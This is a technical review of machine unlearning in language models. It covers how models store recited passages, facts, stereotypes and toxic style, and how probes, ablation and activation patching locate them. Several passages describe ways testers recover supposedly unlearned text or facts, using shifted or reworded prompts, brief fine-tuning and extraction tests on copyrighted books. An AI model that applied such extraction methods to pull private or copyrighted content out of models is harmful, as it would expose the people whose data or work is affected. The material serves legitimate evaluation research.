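# Memorized Text, Stereotyped Associations and Toxic Style as Targets for Removal from Language Models

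## What a language model stores and what it means to remove it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a text. Its developers choose the training text and the training procedure. They do not choose what the network picks up along the way, and afterwards they often find passages, facts and habits in it that they would rather it did not have. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a finished model lose some chosen part of this content without training a new model from scratch. Four short prompts bring out four kinds of content that unlearning might aim at:

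- "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive, were proud"
- "What is the capital of France?"
- "The doctor said that"
- "You are such a piece of"

Whether one method can deal with all four depends partly on whether the network holds and produces them in the same way.

The Dursley prompt, which *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses in an experiment, comes from the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel. A model that carries on in J. K. Rowling's own words shows verbatim memorization: the ability to continue a training passage word for word when given its beginning. The usual test cuts a passage into a prefix and a suffix, feeds in the prefix, and checks whether the exact suffix comes out. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, make each part 50 tokens long (a token is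 a word or a piece of one). Models usually pick each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the test works out how likely the whole suffix is:

$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j}\Pr(z_t\mid z_{1:t-1})$$

Here $z$ is the passage, $a$ the length of the prefix and $j$ the length of the suffix. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, it would produce a full fifty-token suffix only about 0.5% of the time, because the fifty probabilities are multiplied together. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the probability of the full suffix is at least 0.1%, which a suffix of this length almost never reaches unless the model has memorized it.

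Factual recall is the ability to produce a specific piece of information however the question is worded. A model that can recall that Paris is the capital of France, for example, can also finish "The French government sits in the city of". That fact is harmless, but the same ability can supply a private person's address or a step in making a pathogen. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) tests for factual recall by training models on documents about invented events and then asking questions about those events, so the model has to use what it learned in a different kind of text.

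The phrase "memorized facts" therefore covers both text that a model can recite and facts that it can give in answer to a question. A model may complete an encyclopaedia's sentence about an obscure chemist, including the birthplace, and still fail when asked where the chemist was born. It may also answer the question but be unable to recite any document that contains the answer, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe as very common. Deleting the recited sentence need not delete the fact, or the other way round, and a tester who never rewords the question cannot tell which is gone. A right answer may also be an inference or a good guess. In an example from Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, the training text mentions that A studies under B and, elsewhere, that B teaches at university X, so a capable model can work out where A studies even though no document says so.

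Nothing in "The doctor said that" settles the doctor's sex. A model that leans towards "he" is drawing on a stereotyped association, a learned link between a social group and an attribute that shifts its predictions where group membership is irrelevant. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) measures the lean as a ratio, using a nurse:

$$y=\frac{p(\text{he}\mid\text{The nurse said that})}{p(\text{she}\mid\text{The nurse said that})}$$

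A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 means that the model favours "she". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that almost all of 22 models favour the expected pronoun for each occupation. Neither pronoun is a wrong answer. The fault lies in how often the model uses each one over many sentences, so a developer can hardly correct it by removing the word "he" from the model.

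Toxic style is a tendency to write abusive or insulting text across many subjects and prompts. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave the last prompt to GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The most likely next word was an obscenity, and the next most likely were "work", "trash" and "garbage". One insult is poor evidence of toxic style, since the model might be repeating a memorized line from a film script. Lee and colleagues therefore used 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text from language models and scored the output with an automated detector.

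### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, that is, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in GPT-2 medium), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (24 in that model). A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

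$$h_\ell=h_{\ell-1}+\text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})+\text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. After the last layer the model compares the total with every token in its vocabulary and so arrives at probabilities for the next one. Because everything is a sum, researchers can ask what each component put in.

Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" begins with nothing about France in it, and attention heads have to bring that over from the earlier word. The other component, the MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, also "feed-forward layer"), works on one position at a time. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed treating it as a kind of memory, and Lee and colleagues write the idea out like this:

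$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(x\cdot k_i)$$

Each $k_i$ is a key, a fixed pattern of numbers, and the product $x\cdot k_i$ is large when the input resembles that pattern. Each $v_i$ is a fixed value vector, which the block adds to the residual stream in proportion to the match. With the simplest choice of the function $\sigma$, if a key scores 3 against the current input, the block adds three times the value vector. A score of −2 becomes zero, and the block adds nothing for that pair. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 such pairs in every layer, a little over 98,000 in all. A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so one can compare it directly with the vocabulary to see which words it makes more likely.

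In the ideal case, a key would match "France" together with "capital", and its value vector would make "Paris" a more likely next word. In real networks, a single key often responds to several things that a human reader would consider unrelated, and many properties do not belong to any one key-value pair. Researchers therefore also look for directions, which are lines in the space of possible vectors along which some property varies. For example, moving the residual stream one way along a direction might make the text more toxic, and moving it the other way might make it less so. Many newer models compute the coefficient $m_i$ in a more elaborate way than the formula shows, but the result is still a weighted sum of value vectors.

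A model's weights (the keys, the value vectors and the numbers inside the attention heads) are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes for each input. Anything a model can recite without help from the prompt must be stored in its weights in some form, but the experiments that look for it mostly measure or change activations.

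### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Localization, finding which parts of a network a behaviour depends on, relies on a few standard tools that support quite different conclusions.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property off a model's activations. To build one for toxicity, a researcher runs thousands of labelled comments through the model, saves the activations, and fits a vector $w$ that separates the toxic comments from the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models picked up linguistic properties incidentally, so a probe could detect them even when the task did not require them. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a property is absent, because the property may be present in a form too complicated for the classifier. A more complex classifier,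 however, may learn the property from the labels and succeed on almost any activations. One check is to fit the same probe to random labels. If it does nearly as well, its accuracy on the real labels is little evidence that the activations encode the property.

Ablation switches off a part of the network to see what changes. The researcher sets the output of a head or an MLP block to zero, or to its average over many texts. One can also ablate a direction, by subtracting from an activation $h$ whatever lies along $w$:

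$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

If the behaviour breaks, something the researcher removed was necessary for it, but it is harder to tell what. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" encode that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Losing any of these could stop the model from answering "Rome". An ablation that has no effect can also mislead, because some networks contain backup heads that take over when the usual head fails. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

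Activation patching is more selective, because it copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the state at one spot, such as the output of the MLP block in layer 10, with the saved one. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", that spot carried information about which landmark the sentence concerns. The researcher repeats this for every layer and position of interest. The comparison doesn't pick up English, sentence form or topic, because these are the same in both runs. With an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source prompt, the same procedure locates information about the language of the text. Patching between "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that" would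 test which components tie an occupation to a pronoun.

Copying a state from a working run into a failing one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from a failing run into a working one tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can supply an answer alone, restoring one repairs a failing run, but damaging one does not change a working run. If the answer needs both heads, damaging either one breaks a working run, and restoring only one does not repair a failing run. A patching result also holds only for the kind of prompts tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), with models of up to 6 billion parameters (individual weights), found that the choice of metric and of the corrupted input can change which components seem to matter. Barez and colleagues warn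 that a correct localization does not guarantee control. A researcher may change a component that contributes to a behaviour and find that the model still produces the behaviour another way.

### Removal and suppression

Suppose a publisher asks a developer to stop a model from reciting the Harry Potter novel. The developer assembles a forget set, the examples that the model should lose, and a retain set, the examples that protect what it should keep. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, give the common recipe as a sum of two losses, which further training then tries to make small:

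$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}$$

In the simplest version, the forget term reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the novel's text. The retain term either continues normal training on other text or penalizes the model for departing from its earlier predictions. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term. After some of this training, the Dursley prompt produces something bland, which satisfies the publisher.

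Now a tester starts from the second page instead, or briefly trains the model on a few other chapters, and the missing passage returns. The developer had achieved suppression, meaning that the passage no longer appeared in ordinary use but could still be recovered. Removal means that nobody can recover the content from the model by reasonable effort. The gap between the two is large in practice, at least for facts. The attack in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on information from pretraining. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that one reason is the model's architecture, because a change to the final step, where the model turns its internal state into words, can hide an answer almost completely while the layers below still compute it.

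Defining removal in terms of "reasonable effort" makes it a claim about the attacks that people have tried. One successful attack proves that the information was only suppressed. The evidence for removal is that attacks have failed so far, and a better one may succeed later. Hartmann and colleagues make the same point about memorization in general, that measuring what comes out of a model underestimates what is in it. A model may also lose a fact and still rebuild it from related knowledge, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) stresses. By the definition above, that fact is still recoverable even if no weight holds it directly, so a developer who wants it gone has to decide how much of the related knowledge to remove too.

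*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "removal" differently, to mean cancelling the effect of particular training data. The surest way to do this is to train a new model without those data, but that doesn't necessarily make the content unrecoverable. In the paper's example, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the retrained model might still draw something that looks like Spiderman. Which standard a developer needs depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees that the information is gone, while for harmful knowledge it may be enough to control the model's output.

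Using a forget set and a retain set suits some of the four behaviours better than others. For a recited passage, the forget set seems to be the passage itself, but Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026) note in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that the person requesting removal rarely knows which copies, quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token corpus allow the model to keep reciting it. A stereotype may not come from any offending document. Thousands of individually harmless sentences in which a doctor is a man are enough to make a model associate doctors with men. Bogen and colleagues distinguish discrete pieces of training data, which a developer can find and delete, from latent patterns that a model has learned across many texts. Stereotypes and toxic style look much more like latent patterns.

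### When two mechanisms count as different

Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the way activations, the units that represent something in them, or the operations on them are organised to produce a behaviour. Read strictly, this definition gives almost any two behaviours different mechanisms, since recalling Paris and recalling Rome cannot involve exactly the same activation values. For removal, it is more useful to compare mechanisms in four respects.

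One question is whether the content is stored in early or late layers, in attention heads or MLP blocks, and in a few components or spread thinly across most of the network. Ablation and patching experiments provide direct evidence about this. Most of these experiments used open models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, and the locations they found may not be the same in much larger models.

Content can also take different forms. It may be spread across many weights that each contribute a little and mean nothing alone. It may be a link between an input and an output, such as the ideal key for France and its value vector for Paris. Or it may be a direction, in which case adding the same vector should change the text in the same way whatever the topic. A fair test of a supposed direction therefore uses prompts quite unlike those used to find it.

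A tester can find out what triggers a behaviour by varying the prompt, without examining the network's internals. They can change one word in the prefix of a memorized passage, rephrase the question about the capital, replace the doctor with a plumber, or make a hostile prompt polite without changing its subject. They can then judge how narrow the trigger is by which changes stop the behaviour.

The remaining test asks which wanted abilities share the machinery. The degree of this sharing is called entanglement here, although *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) applies the word more broadly, to links between learned concepts that let forgotten information resurface. A model needs some connection between people and pronouns to continue "The queen said that" correctly, and it needs to recognise insults if it is to help moderate a forum. Barez and colleagues offer a measure called specificity.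 If $s(S,B)$ is the change in behaviour $B$ when a researcher disables components $S$, then

$$\text{Specificity}(S,B)=\frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'}|s(S,B')|}$$

where the sum runs over the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Imagine an ablation that lowers a recitation score by 0.4 and each of two control scores by 0.05. Specificity is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Had both control scores also fallen by 0.4, it would be one third. The figure is only as good as the list of controls, and an ability that nobody thought to test can suffer unnoticed.

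Two kinds of content can agree on one of these tests and differ on another, because separate parts of the network determine the results. The formula for the MLP block allows a key to match few or many inputs, whatever its layer and whatever word its value vector promotes. For example, two key-value pairs in the same layer might each promote a single word. The first has a key that matches only a particular run of words from a novel, and its value vector promotes the next word on the page. The second has a key that matches any question about the French capital, and its value vector promotes "Paris". The pairs agree on place and form, but rewording the prompt disables only the first. Content produced by components in different layers can also share a trigger, as when a single hostile remark about a nurse prompts both an insult and a "she".

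Different methods of intervention require different knowledge about what a model stores. Overwriting a value vector requires knowing where the content is stored and in what form, while filtering incoming prompts requires knowing only what triggers it. A difference between two mechanisms is therefore a reason to treat them differently only if it involves something the proposed method acts on.

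## Recited passages: how word-for-word memory is stored and triggered

When a model continues the Dursley sentence in Rowling's own words, it might be using weights that hold that passage and little else, which the right prefix activates to produce the text token by token. Or it might store only a few distinctive pieces and rebuild the rest with the abilities it uses for any English sentence. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) compares these two hypotheses because they lead to opposite expectations about removal. If dedicated weights hold the passage, a developer can find and change them without affecting the rest of the model. But there is no single set of weights to change if the model rebuilds the passage, and anything that stops the rebuilding is likely to damage ordinary writing too.

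### The search for dedicated weights

The early localization studies looked for such weights directly. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model was trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so they could check its output against the original. They took 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens, fed in the first 50 tokens of each, and let the model continue by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. The model completed 442 paragraphs without an error. For comparison, they used another 12,422 paragraphs on which it matched at most ten tokens before its first error.

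Stoehr and colleagues then computed gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each weight would change the model's error on a text. Memorized paragraphs had relatively larger gradients in the lower layers. When they looked for weights that would affect the memorized paragraphs but not the others, attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out. This head attends mostly to rare tokens, such as "Washington" or "Subscribe", the kind of word that would identify a particular passage.

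As a check, Stoehr and colleagues trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps, to make the memorized paragraphs less likely while trying to keep other paragraphs unchanged. This disrupted the memorized paragraphs more, and the others less, than training all the weights did. Training an equally small random selection of weights did not work, so the weights with the largest gradients do matter. Even so, they found it hard to remove memorized paragraphs without changing the rest, and they described memorization as spread over many layers and components.

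In a study from the same period, Chang, Thomason and Jia found memorized text elsewhere, in the neurons of the MLP blocks (their key-value pairs). They compared methods for finding the neurons on which a memorized sequence depends. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (Suri, Anand and Bhaskar, 2025) reports that the most promising methods came from network pruning and identified neurons that mattered. But deleting those neurons often damaged other memorized sequences, and the same neurons took part in general language tasks.

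Stoehr and colleagues found an attention head and Chang and colleagues found MLP neurons for several reasons. Chang and colleagues searched only among MLP neurons, so they could not have found an attention head. They also used short texts such as idioms, URLs and quotations, while Stoehr and colleagues used whole paragraphs. In addition, Stoehr and colleagues relied on gradients. A large gradient marks a weight where a small change has a big effect, but the model may store the information elsewhere. When they tried activation patching on the same model, it identified different components than the gradients had.

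### Pairs of models, with and without the text

All of this work started from finished models, so researchers couldn't tell what a model would have written if it had never seen the passage. Huang and colleagues solved that problem by training models in pairs. They took a saved checkpoint of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, and continued its training twice on the same data, except that for one copy they replaced a few training examples with new passages, repeated at regular intervals. The passages were 256 tokens long and came from internet text published after the Pile's cutoff date. This produced an exposed model that could recite the passages and a control model that had never been trained on them.

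In a test with 160-million-parameter models, the control model also predicted about a quarter of the roughly 2,000 tokens that the exposed model had recited correctly. General knowledge of the language was enough to predict these tokens without memory of the passage.

In another experiment, on the exposed model alone, Huang and colleagues tested which recited tokens depend on the prefix. They replaced the internal state at one prefix token, in one layer, with the state from a random piece of text, and checked whether the model still produced the next memorized token. Many recited tokens did not depend on the prefix, though all of them should have if the prefix unlocked a stored passage as a whole. The dependent share fell as the recitation went on. The independent tokens tended to follow from nearby grammar instead: a direct object depended on its verb, or a closing parenthesis on the opening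 one. In the Dursley sentence, one of their examples, one word depends on the prefix and another doesn't. In passages with no clear structure, the recited tokens depended more on rare words in the prefix, which agrees with what Stoehr and colleagues saw in their attention head. The same patterns appeared in a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

In the most informative experiment, Huang and colleagues gave both models the same prefix and copied internal states from the exposed model into the control. Copying the state after the last layer made the control produce the next memorized token 85% of the time, so the two models' states were largely interchangeable. They then tested, at each layer, whether the control's own components could replace the exposed model's. For an MLP block, they compared three success rates: $p_{\text{none}}$, when they copied the states around the block but not its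 input or output; $p_{\text{in}}$, when they also copied the input and let the control's own block process it; and $p_{\text{out}}$, when they copied the block's output from the exposed model.

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

If the three rates were 10%, 40% and 60%, $R$ would be 30/50, or 60%. A block never trained on the passage would then do 60% of what the exposed model's block does. In most layers, the measured $R$ was above 50% for both attention and MLP blocks.

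The interventions worked for one or two tokens, but by four tokens the success rate was close to zero, so no single copied state contained the passage. This is strong evidence against the passage being stored in one place, but weaker evidence against dedicated weights. The copied input already includes whatever the exposed model's earlier layers added, so a high $R$ shows only that the weights of this particular layer are not special. $R$ was only about 30% for the MLP blocks of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4, and Huang and colleagues think that these components probably do store memorized information. They are all low in the network, where Stoehr and colleagues had found their gradients. It seems most likely that the lower layers hold a modest amount of information specific to the passage and that general language ability supplies much of the rest. However, the patching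 between models used only the 160-million-parameter pair.

Two simpler findings fit this mixture. Later checkpoints, which are better language models, memorized longer stretches after the same number of exposures. The models also generally memorized normal passages better than the same tokens in shuffled order. Shuffled passages are full of unusual strings, so they should have been easy to memorize if memorization only meant looking up a text by one such string.

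Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied separately how a recitation starts and how it continues. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M recites perfectly and shortened each prefix until the recitation broke down. One prefix ends by calling someone a South Korean fencer. The memorized text has a full stop there, but given the shortened prefix, the model predicts "who" and continues with a different sentence. They then searched for the circuit behind each task, meaning the smallest set of connections between heads and MLP blocks that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance. At most 5% of the connections were enough for either starting or continuing. Circuits that could start a recitation could also sustain it, but circuits that only sustained it could not start one. Circuits that prevented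 recitation also worked on program code, emails and web pages, while those that induced it were more tied to one type of text.

A circuit is a list of the connections that one behaviour needs. Other behaviours may need the same ones, so the five per cent figure does not establish that there is a dedicated mechanism. The sample also contains many formulaic biographies of athletes, which a model can partly complete from the pattern.

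### Exact matches that need little memory

A model that receives "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2" can continue the series correctly even if it never saw the file. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, therefore sorted the passages that Pythia models complete word for word, 32 tokens from a 32-token prefix, into three classes:

- **Recited:** the passage has at least six duplicates in the training text. Software licences and liturgy are typical.
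- **Reconstructed:** the passage is a simple repeating or counting pattern.
- **Recollected:** everything else, which means passages that the model apparently memorized after only a few exposures.

Recited passages were the majority at every model size. The recollected share grew from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). A statistical model that handled each class separately was better at predicting which passages Pythia would memorize than one that treated them all alike.

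Whether recollection exists is doubtful. Huang and colleagues manually examined the rarest sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model seemed to have memorized. All were templates, slight variants of more common texts, ordered or repeating series, or combinations of frequent patterns. They also inserted passages into training exactly once, and a model of the same size could afterwards recite only about 12 tokens at its best.

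Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, tested whether the classes match differences inside the models. They reasoned that if recited, reconstructed and recollected passages involve different mechanisms, a model's attention heads should behave differently on each. They recorded attention patterns from Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters and trained small image-recognition networks to tell the classes apart. They judged each scheme by the F1 score of its worst class. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 100. The scheme of Prashanth and colleagues, with unmemorized text added as a fourth class, scored 64.7. A simpler scheme with three classes scored 89.0. Its classes are unmemorized text, "guessed" passages, where the prefix largely determines the suffix, and "recalled" passages, which are all other memorized passages.

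The gap remains after adjusting for the fact that three classes are easier to tell apart than four. On a scale where random guessing scores 0, the two figures become about 53 and 84. A scheme that kept the original, narrower definition of reconstructed text and only merged the other two memorized classes scored 87.7 before rescaling, almost as high as the winner. So the main problem was separating recited from recollected text. The number of copies in the training data strongly affects whether a model memorizes a passage, but has no visible effect on how its attention heads retrieve it.

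The classifiers relied most on attention in the lower layers for guessed passages and in the top layers for recalled ones, where each token drew on the few tokens just before it. This helps explain the earlier disagreement over location. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the memorized samples in Stoehr and colleagues' study were program code, whose strict syntax makes it easy to guess, so the low-layer attention head may have more to do with guessing than with memory in general. This evidence is indirect, because Dentan and colleagues inferred which layers matter from the classifiers instead of switching those layers off in the language model. They also left out the MLP blocks entirely.

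Deleting a passage that any competent model would guess achieves nothing, because the model will produce it again from the pattern. A developer who receives a removal request should therefore first check whether a model that never saw the text also produces it.

### Unlearning and altered prompts

Huang and colleagues tried gradient ascent (the reversed training described earlier), the sparse fine-tuning of Stoehr and colleagues, and neuron pruning on GPT-Neo 125M. Each target was a 50-token suffix that the model recited from a 50-token prefix. After unlearning, they tested each passage again with about a thousand altered prompts. Some prompts ran up to 20 tokens further into the passage or kept only the last part of the prefix. Others replaced one word with a similar one. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of the longest exact match.

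| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | One word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning together, the share of passages the model recited in full rose from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning held up better, but often because it made the model repeat itself senselessly when the prompt changed.

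The figures for altered prompts are the best of many attempts, and the number of attempts alone would produce some of the increase. Some of the shifted prompts also include up to 20 tokens of the answer. But an attacker can also try a thousand prompts, and someone looking for a copyrighted chapter may well own a copy and could supply those tokens. All three methods therefore achieved suppression, as this report uses the term. The result is also consistent with recitation being able to begin from many different states of the model, since training against one prefix affects only some of them.

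### Newer methods

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce recitation in general rather than remove particular passages. They collected 16,000 web passages that a model came closest to reciting, had another model paraphrase each one, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrase to the original. None of the test passages came from this training set. With Llama3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the share of book excerpts that the model largely reproduced fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, and the share of web excerpts fell from 33.4% to 21.6%. Ordinary unlearning on the book excerpts themselves reduced the book figure to zero or nearly zero, but left the web figure at about 28%.

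The training therefore reduced a general tendency to recite rather than deleting texts. In a variant of the training, Chen and colleagues trained Tulu3-8B, an instruction-following model built on Llama, with a line in the prompt that either allowed or forbade copying. When the line forbade it, the model reproduced 7.6% of web excerpts, down from 19.9% before the training. When the line allowed it, the model still produced 27.5% of a set of famous texts on request, compared with 28.0% before. As Chen and colleagues note, the model still contains the passages, since it can recite them when permitted.

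Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edit weights directly. They pick positions in the unwanted suffix and find MLP neurons that contribute to the memorized token there. Then they rewrite those neurons' value vectors. The change to a vector is

$$\Delta v=\arg\min_z\lVert W_U^\top z-\delta\,e_t\rVert^2$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, $e_t$ singles out the memorized token, and $\delta$ is the change they want in its score. In other words, the edit pushes that token's score down and disturbs the scores of all other tokens as little as possible.

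The main test of the method used OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, and 634 continuations of 20 tokens. A continuation counted as recoverable if any of 21 attempts came close to the original wording. Five vector updates per passage left 24.45% recoverable, and a limit of twenty left 2.05%. An earlier editing method, REVS, left 32.02% after about 376 updates. REVS did better than the new method on the other three models tested (OLMo-1B, SmolLM-360M and Llama2-7B).

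One control experiment bears on whether the chosen value vectors store the passages. When these vectors were set to zero instead of rewritten, 71.92% of the passages remained recoverable. If the vectors had simply contained the passages, deleting them should have worked about as well as rewriting them. Most of the benefit of rewriting seems to come from newly suppressing the memorized token, which also happens in other texts. In contexts where the same token was the right answer, the five-update version damaged 19.31% of predictions and the twenty-update version 53.34%. Damage also accumulates across edits. After 100 passages in a row, with five updates each, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) had risen from 16.6 by an average of 53 points. The increase ranged from 1.5 to 108, depending on the order of the edits.

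Hakimi and colleagues varied the decoding but always started from the original prefix, so they did not test their method on the shifted and reworded prompts that defeated gradient ascent. Their method might do somewhat better than gradient ascent on these prompts, since an edited value vector has its effect whenever its neuron is active, whatever the prompt. But a prompt that leads to the same words through other neurons would bypass the edit. They claim only to have reduced reproduction under the conditions they tested.

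Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, leave the weights alone and alter activations while the model is writing. To find out where to intervene, they compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text:

$$\omega_t=\log\frac{P_t}{Q_t}$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual token at position $t$, and $Q_t$ is the reference model's probability for the same token. In their example, the training data contain "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". $\omega_t$ is near zero at "is", which both models give a high probability after "phone number", but large at the digits, which only the exposed model gives a high probability. Across twelve combinations of model and data, the top 10% of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive difference. This agrees well with Huang and colleagues' description of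 a few memorized tokens in a text that is otherwise easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues use the positions with high $\omega_t$ to calculate one direction that detects recitation and another that counteracts it. They apply the correction only when the detector exceeds a threshold.

On Pythia-6.9B, this cut the share of test sequences the model recited from 89.31% to 6.96%, but perplexity rose from 19.46 to 29.15. On Pythia-2.8B, the share fell from 52.87% to 6.93%, and perplexity rose by 30%. Steering can also change the wording while leaving the content largely intact. With weak steering on Pythia-2.8B, exact reproduction fell from 53.5% to 24.8%, while the share of outputs that were very close in meaning but not identical rose from 30.7% to 35.6%.

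Zhang and colleagues tested altered prompts, with mixed results. For Pythia, they list only the instructions and paraphrases against which steering helped. In one case, the rate of successful extraction fell from 18.5% to 7.2%. They ran a more complete test on Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained on 100 invented customer records. With three copies of each record in the training data, differently worded requests for the full record retrieved it 77% to 79% of the time. Strong steering cut this to 1% at most, so the method withstood rewording in this test, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 61% to 22%. With eight copies of each record, even the original request still retrieved 84% of the records in full despite steering. Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, anyone with a copy of them can run the model without it.

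### Location, form, trigger and entanglement

In models of this size, the evidence suggests that the part of a memory specific to one passage is stored in the low layers, while the rest is spread across the whole network. The best place to intervene may be different. Output Vector Editing made 84% to 91% of its updates in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, close to where the model selects a word. A developer can block a recitation there without changing whatever the earlier layers have stored.

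The form in which a recited passage is stored is less clear. Different tokens in the passage depend on different things, so it is not one key with one value vector. It is also not a direction, meaning a property that varies across all topics. But the tendency to recite does look somewhat like a general property. ParaPO reduced it for texts outside the training set, and the circuits that prevented recitation in Lasy and colleagues' experiments carried over from encyclopaedia articles to code and email. Reducing recitation in general may be easier than deleting one chosen text.

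Stoehr and colleagues tested how sensitive recitation is to the prompt by replacing the tokens of a prefix one at a time with random ones. In one paragraph, changing the single word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, shortened the exact match by 45 tokens out of 50. On average, though, memorized continuations were harder to disrupt than other text. A prompt can also trigger recitation without containing any of the passage. Suri and colleagues named a famous novel and asked a Gemma model for its first few lines. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama3.1-8B for famous books and poems by title and author, it gave a recognisable version of 26.5% of them. A filter that looks for known prefixes would miss such requests.

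Some parts of a memorized passage are more entangled with the model's other abilities than others. The digits of Alice's phone number have little to do with any other ability, but the grammar that joins one memorized phrase to the next is the same grammar the model uses everywhere. Removal can also suppress recitation that developers want to keep. After ParaPO training without the permission line, Llama3.1-8B could produce only 1.5% of the famous texts, down from 26.5%. A developer who wants a model to quote the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* but not a living author's novel needs it to treat the two texts differently, even though it probably recites both in the same way.

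## Facts: how they are recalled and how they differ from recited passages

A model can recall a fact in any wording, so the mechanism that links the Space Needle to Seattle must respond to the landmark itself rather than to a particular sequence of words. This gives researchers a more definite target to look for than a recited passage does.

### From the subject to the answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for it with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the subject of a sentence and then repairs one internal state at a time. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save every state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so later layers get little usable information about the landmark. Then they run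 the noisy prompt again, but put back the clean state at one token in one layer and let the rest of the network compute from there. The importance of that state for the answer $o$ is its indirect effect:

$$\text{IE}=P(o\mid\text{noise, one state restored})-P(o\mid\text{noise})$$

They repeated this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) could complete correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points. This strong effect at the end of the name was a new finding. States at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there.

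At that token, the MLP blocks accounted for 6.6 points and the attention heads for 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues got these figures by restoring about ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring the output of a single block made hardly any difference. When they repeated the test with the MLP blocks frozen in their corrupted state, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in the higher layers still did. A clean copy of the name therefore helps little until the MLP blocks have processed it.

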